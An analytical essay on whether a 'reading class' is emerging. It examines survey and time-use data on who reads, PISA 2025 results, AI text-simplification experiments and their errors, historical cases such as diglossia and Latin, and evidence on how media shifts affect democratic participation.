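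One objection is that books are cheap. About half of Americans have a library card, according to YouGov, and borrowing a novel is free. Harrington could answer that the quiet needed for reading is expensive. A parent who works evenings may have to leave a child with a screen, while a richer parent can pay someone to play with the child or read aloud. That is plausible, but if money matters this much, reading should depend heavily on income and decline less among the better-off.

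### Education, income and race

*The decline in reading for pleasure in the US*, a manuscript version of a time-use study by Bone, Bu and colleagues, compares how likely different social groups were to read on a given day, either for themselves or with children. In 2023, people with postgraduate education were 2.93 times as likely to read as people who had at most finished high school. The highest income group was 1.57 times as likely to read as the lowest, and Black Americans were 45 percent less likely to read than white Americans. All three gaps had widened since 2003, although most earlier research had found such gaps stable or shrinking.

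Education therefore separates readers from non-readers more sharply than income does, which fits poorly with the idea of long reading as a luxury good. The comparison is rough because people with postgraduate education are a more select group than people in the top income band. The researchers also tested each characteristic separately, so some of the income gap probably reflects education, and some of the racial gap may reflect both income and education.

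Among people who did read, however, education made no difference to how long they spent reading, and the richest spent less time reading than the poorest.

Bone and colleagues measured these gaps as ratios, and a ratio can grow while the difference in percentage points shrinks. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates who read on a given day | 40% | 28% |
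| Other people who read on a given day | 20% | 10% |
| Difference | 20 points | 18 points |
| Ratio | 2 | 2.8 |
| Graduates' share of all readers, if 30% of adults are graduates | 46% | 55% |

Twelve in every hundred graduates stopped reading, compared with ten in every hundred other people, so the gap between the two groups narrowed in percentage points. But those who stopped were less than a third of the graduates who had been readers and half of the readers in the other group, so the gap widened in relative terms.

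The ratio is more useful for judging whether there is a reading class, because it shows who the remaining readers are. In this example, graduates go from a minority of readers to a majority. The difference in points matters more to Harrington's thesis, which is about protection, and being a graduate protected few people here. The ratio would have stayed at 2 if both groups had lost the same proportion of their readers. The American result therefore means that less educated people lost a larger proportion of theirs, but it doesn't mean that educated people kept the habit.

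The divide looks smaller over a whole year. Pew Research Center's *Book reading habits in the U.S. vary by education* reports that 60 percent of adults with a high-school education or less had read at least part of a book in the past 12 months, compared with 78 percent of those with some college and 88 percent of college graduates. The figure was 77 percent for white adults, 69 percent for Black adults and 70 percent for Hispanic adults. A yearly question doesn't capture differences in how often people read, but these results show that most adults without a degree do at least some book reading.

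In relative terms, the education gap is wider for e-books and audiobooks than for print. College graduates were about one and a half times as likely as the least educated group to have read a printed book (76 percent against 50), but about twice as likely to have read an e-book (42 against 20) or listened to an audiobook (35 against 17). So far, making books available on phones has not made reading more equal.

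Education can also matter less than age. Crain describes Dutch time diaries from 1995 in which graduates born after 1969 tended to read fewer hours a week than people with little education born before 1950. Some of those graduates may have read more as they got older, but the researchers found that this increase had been shrinking with each generation since the one born in the 1940s. A reading class that depends on schooling would have trouble sustaining itself if each new set of graduates read less than the last.

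### A fifth of adults and four-fifths of the books

In *The End of Reading Is Here*, Horowitch says that 20 percent of American adults accounted for more than 80 percent of the books read last year, a figure that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) repeats. The figure matches YouGov's December 2025 poll, in which the 19 percent who had read ten or more books accounted for 82 percent of the total. The 4 percent who had read at least 50 accounted for 46 percent.

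These figures are self-reported, and the highest ones look doubtful. If the average was eight books, a hundred people read 800, and the top four read 46 percent of those, which is 368 books, or 92 each. If those four exaggerated and really read 60 each, the total would drop to 672, but the top 19 percent would still account for about 79 percent of it.

The Verasight poll, which found far fewer non-readers, implies a slightly lower figure. It grouped people into bands, such as five to nine books. If people in each band read the middle number, and those in the top band of 20 or more averaged 40, the 21 percent who read at least ten books would account for about 72 percent of all books read. Horowitch's figure may be a little high, but book reading is clearly very concentrated.

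That doesn't make the heavy readers a social class. A few enthusiasts probably do most of the activity in many pastimes, and a single year's poll can't show whether reading has become more concentrated.

Heavy readers are also more mixed than the word "class" implies. In YouGov's poll, people with postgraduate degrees read an average of 13.6 books and a median of five. Those with a high-school education or less averaged 4.6, with a median of zero. At least half of the second group read nothing, so the rest must have averaged more than nine books each.

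Adults who stopped at high school also far outnumber those with postgraduate degrees. They make up roughly 38 percent of adults in the United States, compared with 13 percent for postgraduates, so each group read about 22 percent of all the books (38 × 4.6 and 13 × 13.6 both come to about 175 out of 800). This supports Jacobs, who dislikes the term "reading class" because he finds readers at every level of society. He thinks people who love reading are mostly born that way.

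College graduates were more likely to read literary fiction, politics, historical fiction and academic books, while people without degrees were slightly more likely to read young-adult novels and books about religion. Similar shares of both groups read romance and fantasy. Literary Hub's *On the So-Called Reading Crisis as Class Warfare* draws on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's argument that taste marks people's class, and criticizes recent articles on reading for neglecting it. The criticism is fair when critics treat *Doctor Zhivago* as proof of a reading public and a long fantasy novel as proof of decline, since both are long texts.

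### The puzzle in PISA 2025

The latest PISA results seem mixed. Schleicher reports that the gap between high- and low-performing 15-year-olds is the widest PISA has ever recorded. In science it grew by more than 15 points between 2018 and 2025, and the pattern in reading is similar in many countries. But the best-off quarter of students lost the most in reading, which cut their lead over the poorest quarter from 88 points to 77. In the foreword to the results, the OECD calls this the biggest surprise.

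There is no contradiction, because strong and weak students aren't the same groups as rich and poor ones. Another invented example, with four students, shows how both gaps can change at once:

| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Better-off, strong reader | 560 | 560 |
| Better-off, weak reader | 460 | 420 |
| Poorer, strong reader | 490 | 490 |
| Poorer, weak reader | 390 | 370 |
| Gap between better-off and poorer averages | 70 | 60 |
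| Gap between highest and lowest scores | 170 | 190 |

Weak readers fell behind in both the better-off and the worse-off group. The better-off group fell further, which narrowed the social gap, even as the gap between the best and worst readers widened.

Reading scores vary much more within social groups than between them. PISA's designers originally set the reading scale so that scores had a standard deviation of 100 points. With that spread, and if the averages of the four social quarters are evenly spaced, an 88-point gap between the top and bottom quarters accounts for about 11 percent of the variance in scores, and a 77-point gap for about 8 percent. The remaining nine-tenths or so is variation among students from similar backgrounds. Where the overall spread in reading grew while the social gap shrank, the scores of students from similar homes must have moved further apart.

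This counts against the simplest version of Harrington's thesis. If wealth protected students from distraction, the best-off quarter should have lost least. These students are still ahead by nearly four years of learning, at the OECD's usual rate, but their advantage protected them less than one would expect.

Harrington could reply that a quarter of all students is a very broad group, and few of them go to schools that cost $34,000 a year. A small number of well-off families could be protecting their children while most are not, which would widen the spread among better-off students, as PISA suggests. In that case, most families who could afford a low-screen childhood don't choose one, and something other than money, such as parents' rules or a school's habits, must separate those who do from those who don't.

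Timing may matter too. Educated Americans once smoked as much as anyone, then quit faster. If smartphone use follows the same course, the 2025 test may have taken place before better-off families cut back.

Some evidence already supports Harrington's view. She notes that some of the sharpest falls in adult literacy have been among the poorest. In the National Literacy Trust's surveys of British children, the gap in enjoyment of reading between pupils on free school meals and other pupils grew from 2.0 points in 2025 to 5.2 in 2026. One year's change doesn't establish a trend, but the gap grew because enjoyment recovered faster among better-off pupils, as she would expect.

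### Who uses AI to learn?

Harrington was writing about phones, but others have extended the argument to chatbots. In *One book in three weeks?*, Piotrowska (2026) argues that AI will deepen a class divide between British universities because it offers a shortcut to students who never learned the value of the work it lets them skip. A colleague at Oxford Brookes, a former polytechnic, told her that most undergraduates there don't read at all and rely on simplistic AI summaries. Academics at older, more selective universities told her that their students still read and write well. One at Liverpool said that students given an exercise using AI treated it almost like an infectious disease.

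These are a few lecturers' impressions. Selective universities also choose students partly for the skills that reading builds, so a gap would exist even without AI. And elite students are not always so wary. Horowitch heard about a Harvard student who struggled with Anthony Burgess's *A Clockwork Orange* and had ChatGPT "translate" it into easier language. Margaret Rennix, who supports humanities and social-science teaching at Harvard, told Horowitch that some students think professors who assign reading are withholding information by making it harder to get.

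Surveys suggest that educated people use AI more. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults between May and August 2025. Their figures imply that 85 percent of graduates had used a chatbot in the past year, compared with 71 percent of non-graduates. The difference by socioeconomic status was smaller, at 86 percent in the highest group and 78 percent in the lowest. The difference by age was much larger, at 92 percent of those under 35 and 61 percent of those aged 65 or over.

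People volunteered for the survey online, and 69 percent of them were graduates, a far higher share than in Italy as a whole. The levels it reports are therefore probably too high, though the differences between groups may be more reliable.

The researchers also asked what people used chatbots for. Training in AI was the best predictor of using them to learn, create content or find ideas, which the researchers call "capital-enhancing" uses. Training made little difference to whether people used them for company or to look things up. Savoldi and colleagues also cite work by Elisa Bassignana and others, who found that users of lower socioeconomic status reported more use for entertainment. Together these results suggest that more advantaged people get more out of the same tool, although people who already want to learn may be more likely to seek out training.

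But a use classed as "capital-enhancing" doesn't necessarily involve learning. The survey counts asking a chatbot to make a text shorter and more persuasive as content creation, whether the user is a manager tidying a memo or a student avoiding revising an essay. It counts asking for an explanation of Hegel and Kant as learning, even if the user reads the explanation instead of the assigned chapter.

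PISA has a similar gap, since it doesn't record whether students who report asking a chatbot for a summary then read the text. Better-off students are more likely to have lessons on judging AI's output, and Schleicher warns of a possible "AI divide". But nobody has yet shown that richer students use AI to learn while poorer ones use it to avoid learning. If chatbots displace long reading, educated people may be among the first to cut back, since they use chatbots more and have more reading to replace.

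### A class with power, or a hobby?

Griswold, McDonnell and Wright left open whether the reading class would be powerful. Its members might gain prestige as their habit became rarer, or reading might become, in the warning Crain reports, "an increasingly arcane hobby". Horowitch thinks it has become such a hobby. She describes the remaining readers as marginalised and mocked, and quotes Leah Price, a historian of reading at Rutgers University, who compares reading to collecting stamps or growing orchids.

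Her evidence is mostly about people who write or teach for a living. Employment at American newspapers has fallen by 75 percent in two decades. Only 8 percent of college graduates took a humanities degree in 2024, and English and history departments awarded 40 percent fewer degrees than in 2012. Meanwhile, the podcaster Joe Rogan has more than 14 million followers on Spotify. These figures show that writers and scholars have lost jobs and attention, but their readers may be doing well. Americans with postgraduate education are the most likely to read on a given day, and they also tend to be among the best paid.

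The sociologist Max Weber distinguished a class, whose members share an economic position, from a status group, whose members share a way of life that others respect or look down on. Readers are closer to a status group. Many of them also belong to a prosperous class, but they got there through degrees and jobs and would probably stay there if they stopped reading novels.

The surveys also leave out the long reading that gives people the most power. A judge who reads two hundred pages of legal argument a day and watches television in the evening counts as a non-reader in the time diaries, while a retired bus driver who reads three thrillers a week counts as one of the heaviest readers in the country. If "reading class" means people who can follow a long document when money or a legal matter depends on it, polls about books are a poor way to find its members.

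People who carry a book too conspicuously now risk being mocked for "performative reading". Horowitch takes this as a sign that reading has lost status, but it also suggests that reading still carries some prestige, because people would have no reason to fake it unless being seen with a serious book made them look clever.

The sociologists' other claim, that the minority perpetuates itself, has better support. Mariah Evans and colleagues (2010) compared people in 27 countries and found that those who grew up in homes with many books got about three more years of schooling than those from homes with none, after adjusting for their parents' education, occupation and class. The books may not be the cause, since parents who own them may also talk to their children differently or pass on an aptitude for reading. But the finding suggests that families can hand down reading separately from money.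 Few American parents seem to read with their children every day. In the time diaries, 21 percent of adults and older teenagers had a child under nine with them at some point that day, but only 2 percent read with a child.

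## Could readers and non-readers stop understanding each other?

People who read long texts and people who don't are very unlikely to end up speaking different languages, because they share homes and workplaces and talk to each other every day. More plausibly, readers would still understand what non-readers say and watch, but non-readers would no longer understand the laws, contracts and arguments that readers write. AI can already simplify such texts, though in the largest experiment so far this helped only a little outside medicine.

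Harrington makes the boldest version of the claim in an essay for UnHerd (2026). She goes beyond her warning that long reading will become a luxury and describes a very rich aristocracy, sometimes aided by "a small clerical class", presiding over a post-literate mass. She offers no measurements, and nobody seems to have tested whether readers and non-readers understand each other less than before. The evidence is indirect and comes from older cases of divided languages and from experiments on short texts.

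### Language, register and references

Two groups may fail to understand each other because they speak different languages. They may share a language but use registers that some people can't follow. Registers are varieties of a language used for a particular purpose or setting, such as legal prose or casual talk. Or they may understand the same words but bring different references and standards of argument to them.

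Nothing suggests that a language barrier is forming between readers and non-readers. It would show up in the simplest exchanges, such as asking for directions. The OECD found that even most adults with low reading skills understand simple written sentences.

Researchers could test whether formal language is a barrier by giving readers and non-readers the same information in formal prose and in everyday words. If readers understood both versions and non-readers understood only the everyday one, the formal language would be the obstacle. If non-readers understood neither, they would more likely be missing background knowledge or losing track of the reasoning.

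If readers and non-readers relied on different evidence to judge a claim, that would be harder to detect than a gap in comprehension, because both groups could pass the same comprehension test. Suppose people are told that burglaries in their town fell by 8 percent last year. Everyone can repeat the figure, but one person asks how the police counted, while another remembers a neighbour's video of a break-in and decides the figure must be wrong. Researchers would have to ask people what would change their minds, then check whether reading habits explained the answers better than age or politics did.

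### Diglossia

The best-known model of a register barrier is diglossia. Ferguson (*Diglossia*, 1959) used the term for communities that converse in an everyday variety of a language but use a very different formal variety for most writing and formal speech. His main examples were Arabic, Greek, Swiss German and Haitian Creole. A Greek menu of the time listed wine as *inos*, but a diner would ask for *krasi*.

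Children learned the everyday variety at home and the formal one mainly at school. Everyone used the everyday variety for ordinary conversation, so educated people could understand everyone else, but people with little schooling could not understand everything educated people wrote. Similarly, nobody grows up speaking policy prose, and most people need schooling and practice to follow it.

The comparison fails because Classical Arabic and the spoken dialects are further apart than formal and informal English. Classical Arabic marks three grammatical cases on its nouns, for example, while the dialects mark none. Ferguson contrasted such divisions with English, where formality is a continuum. "Purchase" is more formal than "buy", but people say and write both. Someone who reads only messages can therefore move gradually to harder prose.

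Ferguson thought diglossia was likely when a community had a valued body of literature, literacy was limited to a small elite, and several centuries had passed. Harrington's clerical class would be such an elite, but smartphones have been common for only about fifteen years, and nearly everyone in rich countries still learns to read.

Diglossia can last for more than a thousand years, but it can end. Ferguson noticed that people began to see it as a problem when literacy spread and different parts of society needed to communicate more. He expected Greeks to settle on a standard based on the everyday speech of Athens, and in 1976 Greece made everyday Greek its official language. Governments can similarly lower a register barrier by writing more plainly, even if nobody's reading improves. Expert readers would benefit too. Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson (2023) found that American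 lawyers understood and remembered contract terms better in plain English than in legal prose.

### Latin

Latin created a language barrier. The historian Peter Burke explains in *Latin* (2004) that the language had no native speakers by the ninth century, if not before. People went on using it in churches, courts and universities, and some objected that this shut out most of the population. Latin also connected a scattered minority, since scholars in Poland and France could write to each other in it. By convention, they used only Latin for some subjects. The sixteenth-century Polish cardinal Stanislas Hosius, for example, scolded a bishop for writing to him about theology in the vernacular.

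Everyone who knew Latin had learned another language first, so a priest could understand villagers who could not understand a Latin charter. Harrington's argument implies the same one-way pattern. But the villagers could not have understood even a short, simple sentence in Latin, whereas a modern non-reader knows most of the words in a tenancy agreement. Latin is a better precedent for depending on an interpreter, because a villager who wanted to know what a charter meant had to trust whoever explained it.

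### Bernstein, Labov and the question of deficit

In the 1960s Basil Bernstein, a British sociologist who had taught working-class teenagers in London, distinguished two ways of using the same language, which he called codes. People using a restricted code leave a lot unsaid because they assume that listeners share their knowledge and surroundings. People using an elaborated code spell out their meaning so that a stranger can follow. One of his examples compares two children's descriptions of pictures in which boys break a window with a football. One child says that three boys are playing and one of them kicks the ball through the window. The other says "he kicks it and it goes through there", which is clear only to someone looking at the same pictures.

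Bernstein thought middle-class children did better at school partly because teachers expected the elaborated code. Some American psychologists went much further and claimed that poor Black children lacked the language for logical thought.

In *Academic Ignorance and Black Intelligence* (1972), William Labov replied that they had mistaken a difference for a deficit. His team worked with Black children and teenagers in Harlem. Eight-year-old Leon mostly answered an adult's questions with "Nope". For the next interview, the same adult brought potato chips and Leon's best friend, sat on the floor and introduced taboo subjects. The two boys then had so much to say that they kept interrupting each other.

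Labov also compared Larry, a fifteen-year-old, with Charles M., a college-educated man. Larry argued in his local dialect that nobody really knows there is a God, so there is no heaven to go to. Labov laid out this argument as a chain of steps, though he conceded that Larry bent the rules of logic. Charles M. took a hundred words to say that he believed in witchcraft. Labov thought listeners considered Charles M. intelligent because he sounded educated.

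The criticism fits the psychologists better than Bernstein. *Re-reading and rehabilitating Basil Bernstein* (Bolander and Watts, 2009) argues that Labov knew Bernstein's ideas largely at second hand and wrongly treated the restricted code as a dialect. Bernstein's codes described what people tend to say in a given setting, not what they are able to say. He did admit that his papers were obscure.

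This dispute is a reason not to infer too much from a bad test result. Someone who gives up on a dull passage in a reading test may work through a long tenancy agreement when their home depends on it, much as Leon talked freely once the setting changed. But Labov accepted that schools had some useful verbal skills to teach, such as stating the meaning of words explicitly. A person can also argue brilliantly aloud and still be unable to follow thirty pages of print. Today's non-readers include well-paid graduates who speak standard English, so neither dialect nor class reliably predicts who would struggle.

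### Why the failure might run one way

Following a long text takes most of the skills needed to follow a short one, and more. Someone who can follow a forty-page report on housing can normally follow a one-minute video about it, but other viewers of the video may not be able to follow the report, because they would have to remember its earlier claims and revise them as they read.

Doug Belshaw, who writes about digital literacy, rejects the assumption that people acquire knowledge only from books. In *What we mean by 'literacy' changes over time*, he says he reads and writes a lot, sometimes listens to audiobooks, watches short videos and uses language models. If most people mixed formats like this, they would not split into communicative classes. But Belshaw is a keen reader who also uses other media, so his example doesn't show that people who mainly watch videos can follow a long text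 when they need to.

Readers can also misunderstand non-readers. A joke in a video may depend on a song and several earlier videos that its regular viewers know. A judge who had seen none of them could understand every word and still miss the point. Like the child describing the football pictures, the person who made the video assumes that the audience shares the context, and reading more books wouldn't supply it. Unfamiliar references can therefore confuse both groups, whereas register tends to be mainly a barrier for non-readers. Missing a joke is usually less serious, though, than misunderstanding a contract, which may cause someone to lose money.

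### A heating grant

This invented passage shows how a hurried reader can go wrong even when the words are familiar:

> From 1 April, the council will pay a heating grant of £300 to households whose income in the previous tax year was below £20,000. Households that receive the winter supplement are not eligible, unless the council has reduced their supplement under section 4. A household that becomes ineligible during the year need not repay the grant, provided that it reports the change within 28 days.

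Suppose a family earned £18,000 last year and receives a supplement that the council has reduced under section 4. On 1 June the council restores the supplement in full. The family reports this on 10 July.

| Where the reader stops | What the reader concludes about this family |
|---|---|
| "below £20,000" | It gets £300 |
| "are not eligible" | It gets nothing |
| "under section 4" | It gets £300 after all |
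| "need not repay the grant" | It keeps the £300 when its supplement changes |
| "within 28 days" | It has to repay the £300 |

The passage's conclusion reverses three times in 65 words. To get the last step right, a reader has to go back to the second sentence and notice that the exception for reduced supplements stopped covering the family on 1 June. The family reported the change 39 days later, which was too late. The reader also has to infer that people who report late must repay, because that isn't stated in the passage.

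Someone who read only the first sentence would correctly expect £300 in April. Asking only about April would therefore not distinguish them from someone who had followed the whole passage, and nobody would notice the misunderstanding until the council asked for its money back. Easier words wouldn't help much, because few of the words are hard. Readers have to keep track of a rule, an exception and a deadline, and apply them again when the facts change.

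### Google's test of AI simplification

If AI can translate between registers on demand, this kind of barrier may hardly matter. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) tested the idea at Google in a randomised experiment with 4,563 people. The researchers used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to simplify 31 short texts while trying to preserve the information. The texts covered medical research, biology, law, finance, literature and philosophy, and aerospace and computing. Participants had no background in the subject they were given. They read the original, the simplified version or both, then answered two five-option questions on each text.

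People who read the originals got 44.3 percent of answers right, and those who read the simplified versions got 48.2 percent, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 6.3). The gain was much larger for medical research (14.6 points) than for finance (5.5), aerospace and computing (3.8) or law (3.5). The overall gain was about the same when people could not look back at the text.

Guessing alone would get one answer in five right. If people guessed whenever they didn't know an answer, they knew about 30 percent of the answers after reading the original and 35 percent after reading the simplified version ((44.3 − 20) ÷ 80 and (48.2 − 20) ÷ 80). By this estimate, they still lacked about two-thirds of the answers. The simplified medical texts helped most, perhaps because they explained terms such as "fibrosis". Legal texts often depend on conditions and exceptions, as the heating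 grant does, which are harder to simplify.

The experiment may understate how much AI can help someone who wants to understand a document. Participants were paid survey-takers with a reason to finish quickly, and newer models probably simplify better. But the texts were short, because Guidroz and colleagues had cut them after people in a pilot just searched the longer versions for the answers. The study also didn't compare people who read a lot with people who don't, so it can't show whether simplification narrows the gap between them.

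Readers of the simplified texts felt more confident in their answers, and their confidence rose more consistently across subjects than their accuracy did. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor guide to comprehension. This could cause problems outside the experiment, because someone who feels sure they understand a contract has less reason to ask for advice.

### What simplification omits or distorts

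A simplified text can be easier to follow but less accurate. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025), a study of biomedical texts, cites earlier research in which gains in readability often came with factual errors, omissions and shifts in meaning. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) reports on a shared test in which research teams' systems rewrote medical abstracts for the public. These more recent systems did better, and the most fluent were generally also rated highly factual. But large, convincing fabrications still occurred, even when a system had only one line to simplify, and these are harder to spot than the grammatical mistakes that older programs mostly made.

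One of the Google texts contains a small error of this sort. The original describes a lung disease as "increasingly recognized", and the simplified version calls it a condition "that's becoming more common". Doctors could be recognising more cases without the disease becoming more common. Yet this text produced the largest gain on any question, 38 percentage points, because the question was about what the disease does to the lungs. People could do better on the test and still wrongly believe that the disease was becoming more common.

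Simplification can also change how certain a claim sounds. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines this in tasks such as summarising an academic abstract in one sentence and explaining chest X-ray findings to a patient. If a radiologist writes that a shadow may be an infection but the patient reads that it is one, the patient might skip a follow-up scan. *Simplifications are Absolutists* (2025) reports that definitions in simplified language account less well for a word's different senses. That could mislead someone reading a contract, where "consideration" means what each side gives in exchange.

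The heating grant shows how an omission can matter even if every sentence is true. A simplified version might read: "You can get £300 if you earned less than £20,000 last year. You usually can't get it if you receive the winter supplement. Tell us within 28 days if anything changes." The family would probably not apply, because "usually" has replaced the exception that covers them. This version also omits the warning about repayment. A chatbot that asked about the family's income and supplement, then worked through the rules, might be more useful than a simplified text. The Google experiment tested only rewriting, so it can't show how well such a chatbot would work.

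### Who controls the translator

People who rely on a translator also depend on whoever decides what the translation should keep. Guidroz and colleagues made such decisions when they scored their simplified texts. They gave four penalty points for adding a false claim, two each for leaving out a claim or losing nuance, and one for losing specific detail. They based these weights partly on their own judgement of how serious each error was. The choices seem reasonable, and the researchers published them. A company whose chatbot simplified millions of contracts would make similar choices for all its users, few of whom would know what they were.

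A company or government could also slant a translation on purpose. In the experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, most people thought a writing assistant's one-sided suggestions were balanced. Someone who couldn't follow the original text would be even less likely to notice a slant. Translation between registers has caused conflict before. Ferguson mentions serious rioting in Greece in the early twentieth century over a translation of the New Testament into everyday Greek.

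Asking more than one chatbot to explain a text offers some protection against mistakes. If two chatbots each missed an exception one time in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss it only one time in a hundred. But chatbots are trained on much of the same text, so their mistakes probably overlap. Skilled readers can protect everyone else by publicising errors in a summary of a new law, but they are unlikely to see a council's letter to one family. If people stop learning to read laws and official letters because a chatbot is always available, fewer of them will be able to check its explanations.

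### Prose that sounds alike

AI seems to make people's writing more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from a chatbot. Readers judged the stories with AI ideas to be more creative on average, but those stories resembled each other more. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) found that AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards American styles.

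Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2024) found that people's essays became more alike when they wrote with a model trained to follow instructions, but not when they used a model without that training. The similarity came from the model's text, while the parts people wrote themselves stayed about as varied as before, which suggests that the convergence was mostly on the surface. Convergence is also not universal. The 2025 study of AI-written news snippets reported that imitation can increase the variety of meanings while leaving out information about sources.

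More uniform prose could make a register barrier harder to see. The family in the example could ask a chatbot to write to the council in fluent official language. The official might then assume the family understood the rules and reply in the same style. The family could ask the chatbot to explain the reply and draft another letter. Both sides would write in the same register, but the family might still not know why it had to repay the £300.

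## What would such a divide do to democratic debate?

A divide between readers and non-readers would probably leave many people knowing less about politics and voting less often, judging by what happened when television drew Americans away from newspapers. The larger claim that democracy can't survive without a mass reading public has much less support. Some democracies have survived without one, and the Nazis rose to power in a country where nearly everyone could read.

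### The argument at its strongest

Voters have to choose between policies whose drawbacks may not appear for years. A voter deciding on a rent freeze might need to follow an argument about who gains now, how landlords will respond and how many homes builders will put up over the next decade. Readers can go over each step of a printed argument and compare it with what the same politician wrote last year. Cheap books and newspapers gave millions of people such arguments and practice in following them. If most people stop reading such arguments, politicians will gain little by explaining their policies, and those who rely on image and repetition will tend to beat those who explain.

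Marriott argues from history that democracy can't do without print, though he accepts that print can't produce democracy by itself. Before ordinary people could read, European kings impressed them with parades, paintings and fireworks, and few subjects could find out how the state spent its money. In eighteenth-century France, pamphlets and prisoners' memoirs turned royal finances and unjust imprisonment into public scandals. Marriott also cites the historian Orlando Figes, who noted that the English, French and Russian revolutions all came when literacy was approaching 50 percent. One-man or one-party rule followed all three, so the pattern links literacy to upheaval more clearly than to democracy.

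Mary Harrington goes further in UnHerd, arguing that voters who can't absorb campaign promises can't make informed decisions, so elections become rituals while real power moves elsewhere.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the best-known account of the reading public in *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962). In the eighteenth century, merchants, officials and professionals met in coffee houses, salons and reading societies, where they discussed novels and plays and later the government. In principle the better argument won, whatever the speaker's rank, and rulers increasingly had to justify themselves to this public. Habermas thought this public decayed when the mass press, advertising and broadcasting led people to consume culture instead of debating it.

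Habermas's account only partly supports Marriott. It supports the idea that democracy gains when people read and argue together, but not that debate improves as the number of readers grows. He dates the start of the decay to the nineteenth century, when reading was still spreading, and partly blames cheap newspapers. The original public was also small, since people needed property and education to join. In 1990 the philosopher Nancy Fraser objected that it had shut out women and workers, who formed publics of their own.

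### Judging leaders by how they look

The media theorist Joshua Meyrowitz offered a different explanation in *No Sense of Place* (1985). Print had shown voters only a politician's polished remarks, while television also showed the sweating and stammering. He told Horowitch for *The End of Reading Is Here* that voters began to use "dating criteria" instead of "résumé criteria". He had predicted in his 1985 book that this would push them towards populists who distrusted institutions and looked good on screen.

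Meyrowitz's mechanism doesn't require anyone to read less. A person who reads a newspaper every morning can see the same close-up of a nervous candidate that evening. If he is right, getting people to read more books would only partly undo the change.

There is some evidence that reading, or at least the knowledge people get from it, helps protect voters from being swayed by candidates' looks. Gabriel Lenz and Chappell Lawson (2011) found that good looks helped American candidates mainly among voters who knew little about politics and watched a lot of television.

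Video may be less persuasive than critics fear. Sagar (2026), a political theorist who reviewed Marriott's book for UnHerd, repeats its example of a podcast guest's rambling attack on Winston Churchill. The guest sounds foolish on the page, but Sagar argues that listeners don't notice. Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues (2021) tested a similar idea by showing 7,609 Americans either short political videos or detailed transcripts of them. People who saw a video were more likely to believe the events in it had happened, but the videos changed political attitudes only slightly more than the transcripts did. The study doesn't rule out a larger effect from watching such videos for hours every day.

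### Newspapers, television and turnout

People with strong literacy skills are more engaged in politics. In the OECD's first Survey of Adult Skills, published in 2013, they had roughly twice the odds that people with very weak skills had of trusting others and of feeling that they had a say in government. The OECD adjusted for age, gender, education and immigrant background, but it couldn't adjust for everything. People who read well may also get better treatment from officials and have more reason to feel heard.

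Research on education shows that such links can mislead. Educated Americans vote more, but Adam Berinsky and Gabriel Lenz (2011) studied men who went to college because of the Vietnam draft and found little sign that the extra education made them more likely to vote.

Changes in the media provide better evidence. Matthew Gentzkow (2006) compared American cities that got television at different times and estimated that it caused between a quarter and a half of the fall in voter turnout since the 1950s. Newspaper reading and political knowledge also dropped sharply when television arrived. The effect on turnout was largest in midterm elections for Congress, which newspapers covered in detail and television mostly ignored. This suggests that people lost news about their candidates rather than a habit of mind. Television that covered those races well might have done much less harm.

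Gentzkow, Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson (2011) found a matching pattern in newspaper openings and closures since 1869. An extra daily paper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points, and most of that effect came from the first paper in a town.

A study of Italian television comes closest to supporting Marriott's whole argument. Silvio Berlusconi's channels, which showed light entertainment and almost no news, reached some towns several years before others in the 1980s. Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei (2019) found that towns with early access later gave Berlusconi's party about one percentage point more of the vote. People who had watched the channels as children also did worse on adult tests of reading and maths and were less involved in civic life. One point can decide a close election, but it is a small effect to support a theory about the end of democracy.

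Marriott notes that TikTok use is associated with higher votes for populist parties, though this may partly reflect who uses TikTok. Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2021) found stronger evidence about phones by studying the spread of 3G mobile internet across 116 countries. Access to 3G lowered approval of governments and, in Europe, raised the vote for populist opposition parties. But people with 3G also became better at recognising real corruption. Some turned against their governments because they had learned something true, much as Marriott's French pamphlet readers did.

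The evidence on falsehoods is less direct. Mubashir Sultan and colleagues (2024) combined 31 experiments in which 11,561 Americans judged whether news headlines were true. People who did well on tests of analytical thinking were better at telling true headlines from false ones, but education made no significant difference. The experiments didn't measure how much people read, so they can't show whether regularly reading books would help.

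### The 2024 poll of newspaper readers

Horowitch supports her claim that Donald Trump could hardly have won in a print culture with a striking figure. Before the 2024 election, Joe Biden led Trump by 49 points among people who read newspapers. The figure comes from NBC News (2024), which polled 1,000 registered voters that April. Katie Couric Media's *What Your News Preferences Say About How You Vote* gives the newspaper figures, and *Polling News* (2024) gives most of the others:

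| Source of news about the candidates | Biden | Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 70% | 21% |
| National network television | 55% | 35% |
| Cable television | 45% | 53% |
| Social media | 42% | 46% |
| YouTube or Google | 39% | 55% |
| Doesn't follow political news | 27% | 53% |

Only 14 percent of the sample, about 140 people, named newspapers, so the margin of error on Biden's lead among them is about 14 points either way. He was clearly ahead, but the true lead could have been from 35 to 63 points.

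The bigger problem is confounding. Party loyalty is the most obvious factor that could affect both what people read and how they vote. *U.S. Media Polarization and the 2020 Election* (Jurkowitz, Mitchell et al., 2020) found that Democrats trusted a number of news sources much more than Republicans did, and that the gap had grown largely because Republicans had become more distrustful. Someone who thinks the papers are lying about Trump will probably stop reading them.

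Newspaper readers can vote very differently from the electorate as a whole even if newspapers don't change anyone's vote. Suppose, as an invented example, that 400 voters lean Democratic and 400 lean Republican. In each group, 90 percent vote for their own side and 5 percent for the other, whatever they read. If 28 percent of the Democrats and 7 percent of the Republicans read newspapers, there are 140 readers (112 Democrats and 28 Republicans). About 73 percent of these readers vote for Biden and 22 percent for Trump, a lead of 51 points.

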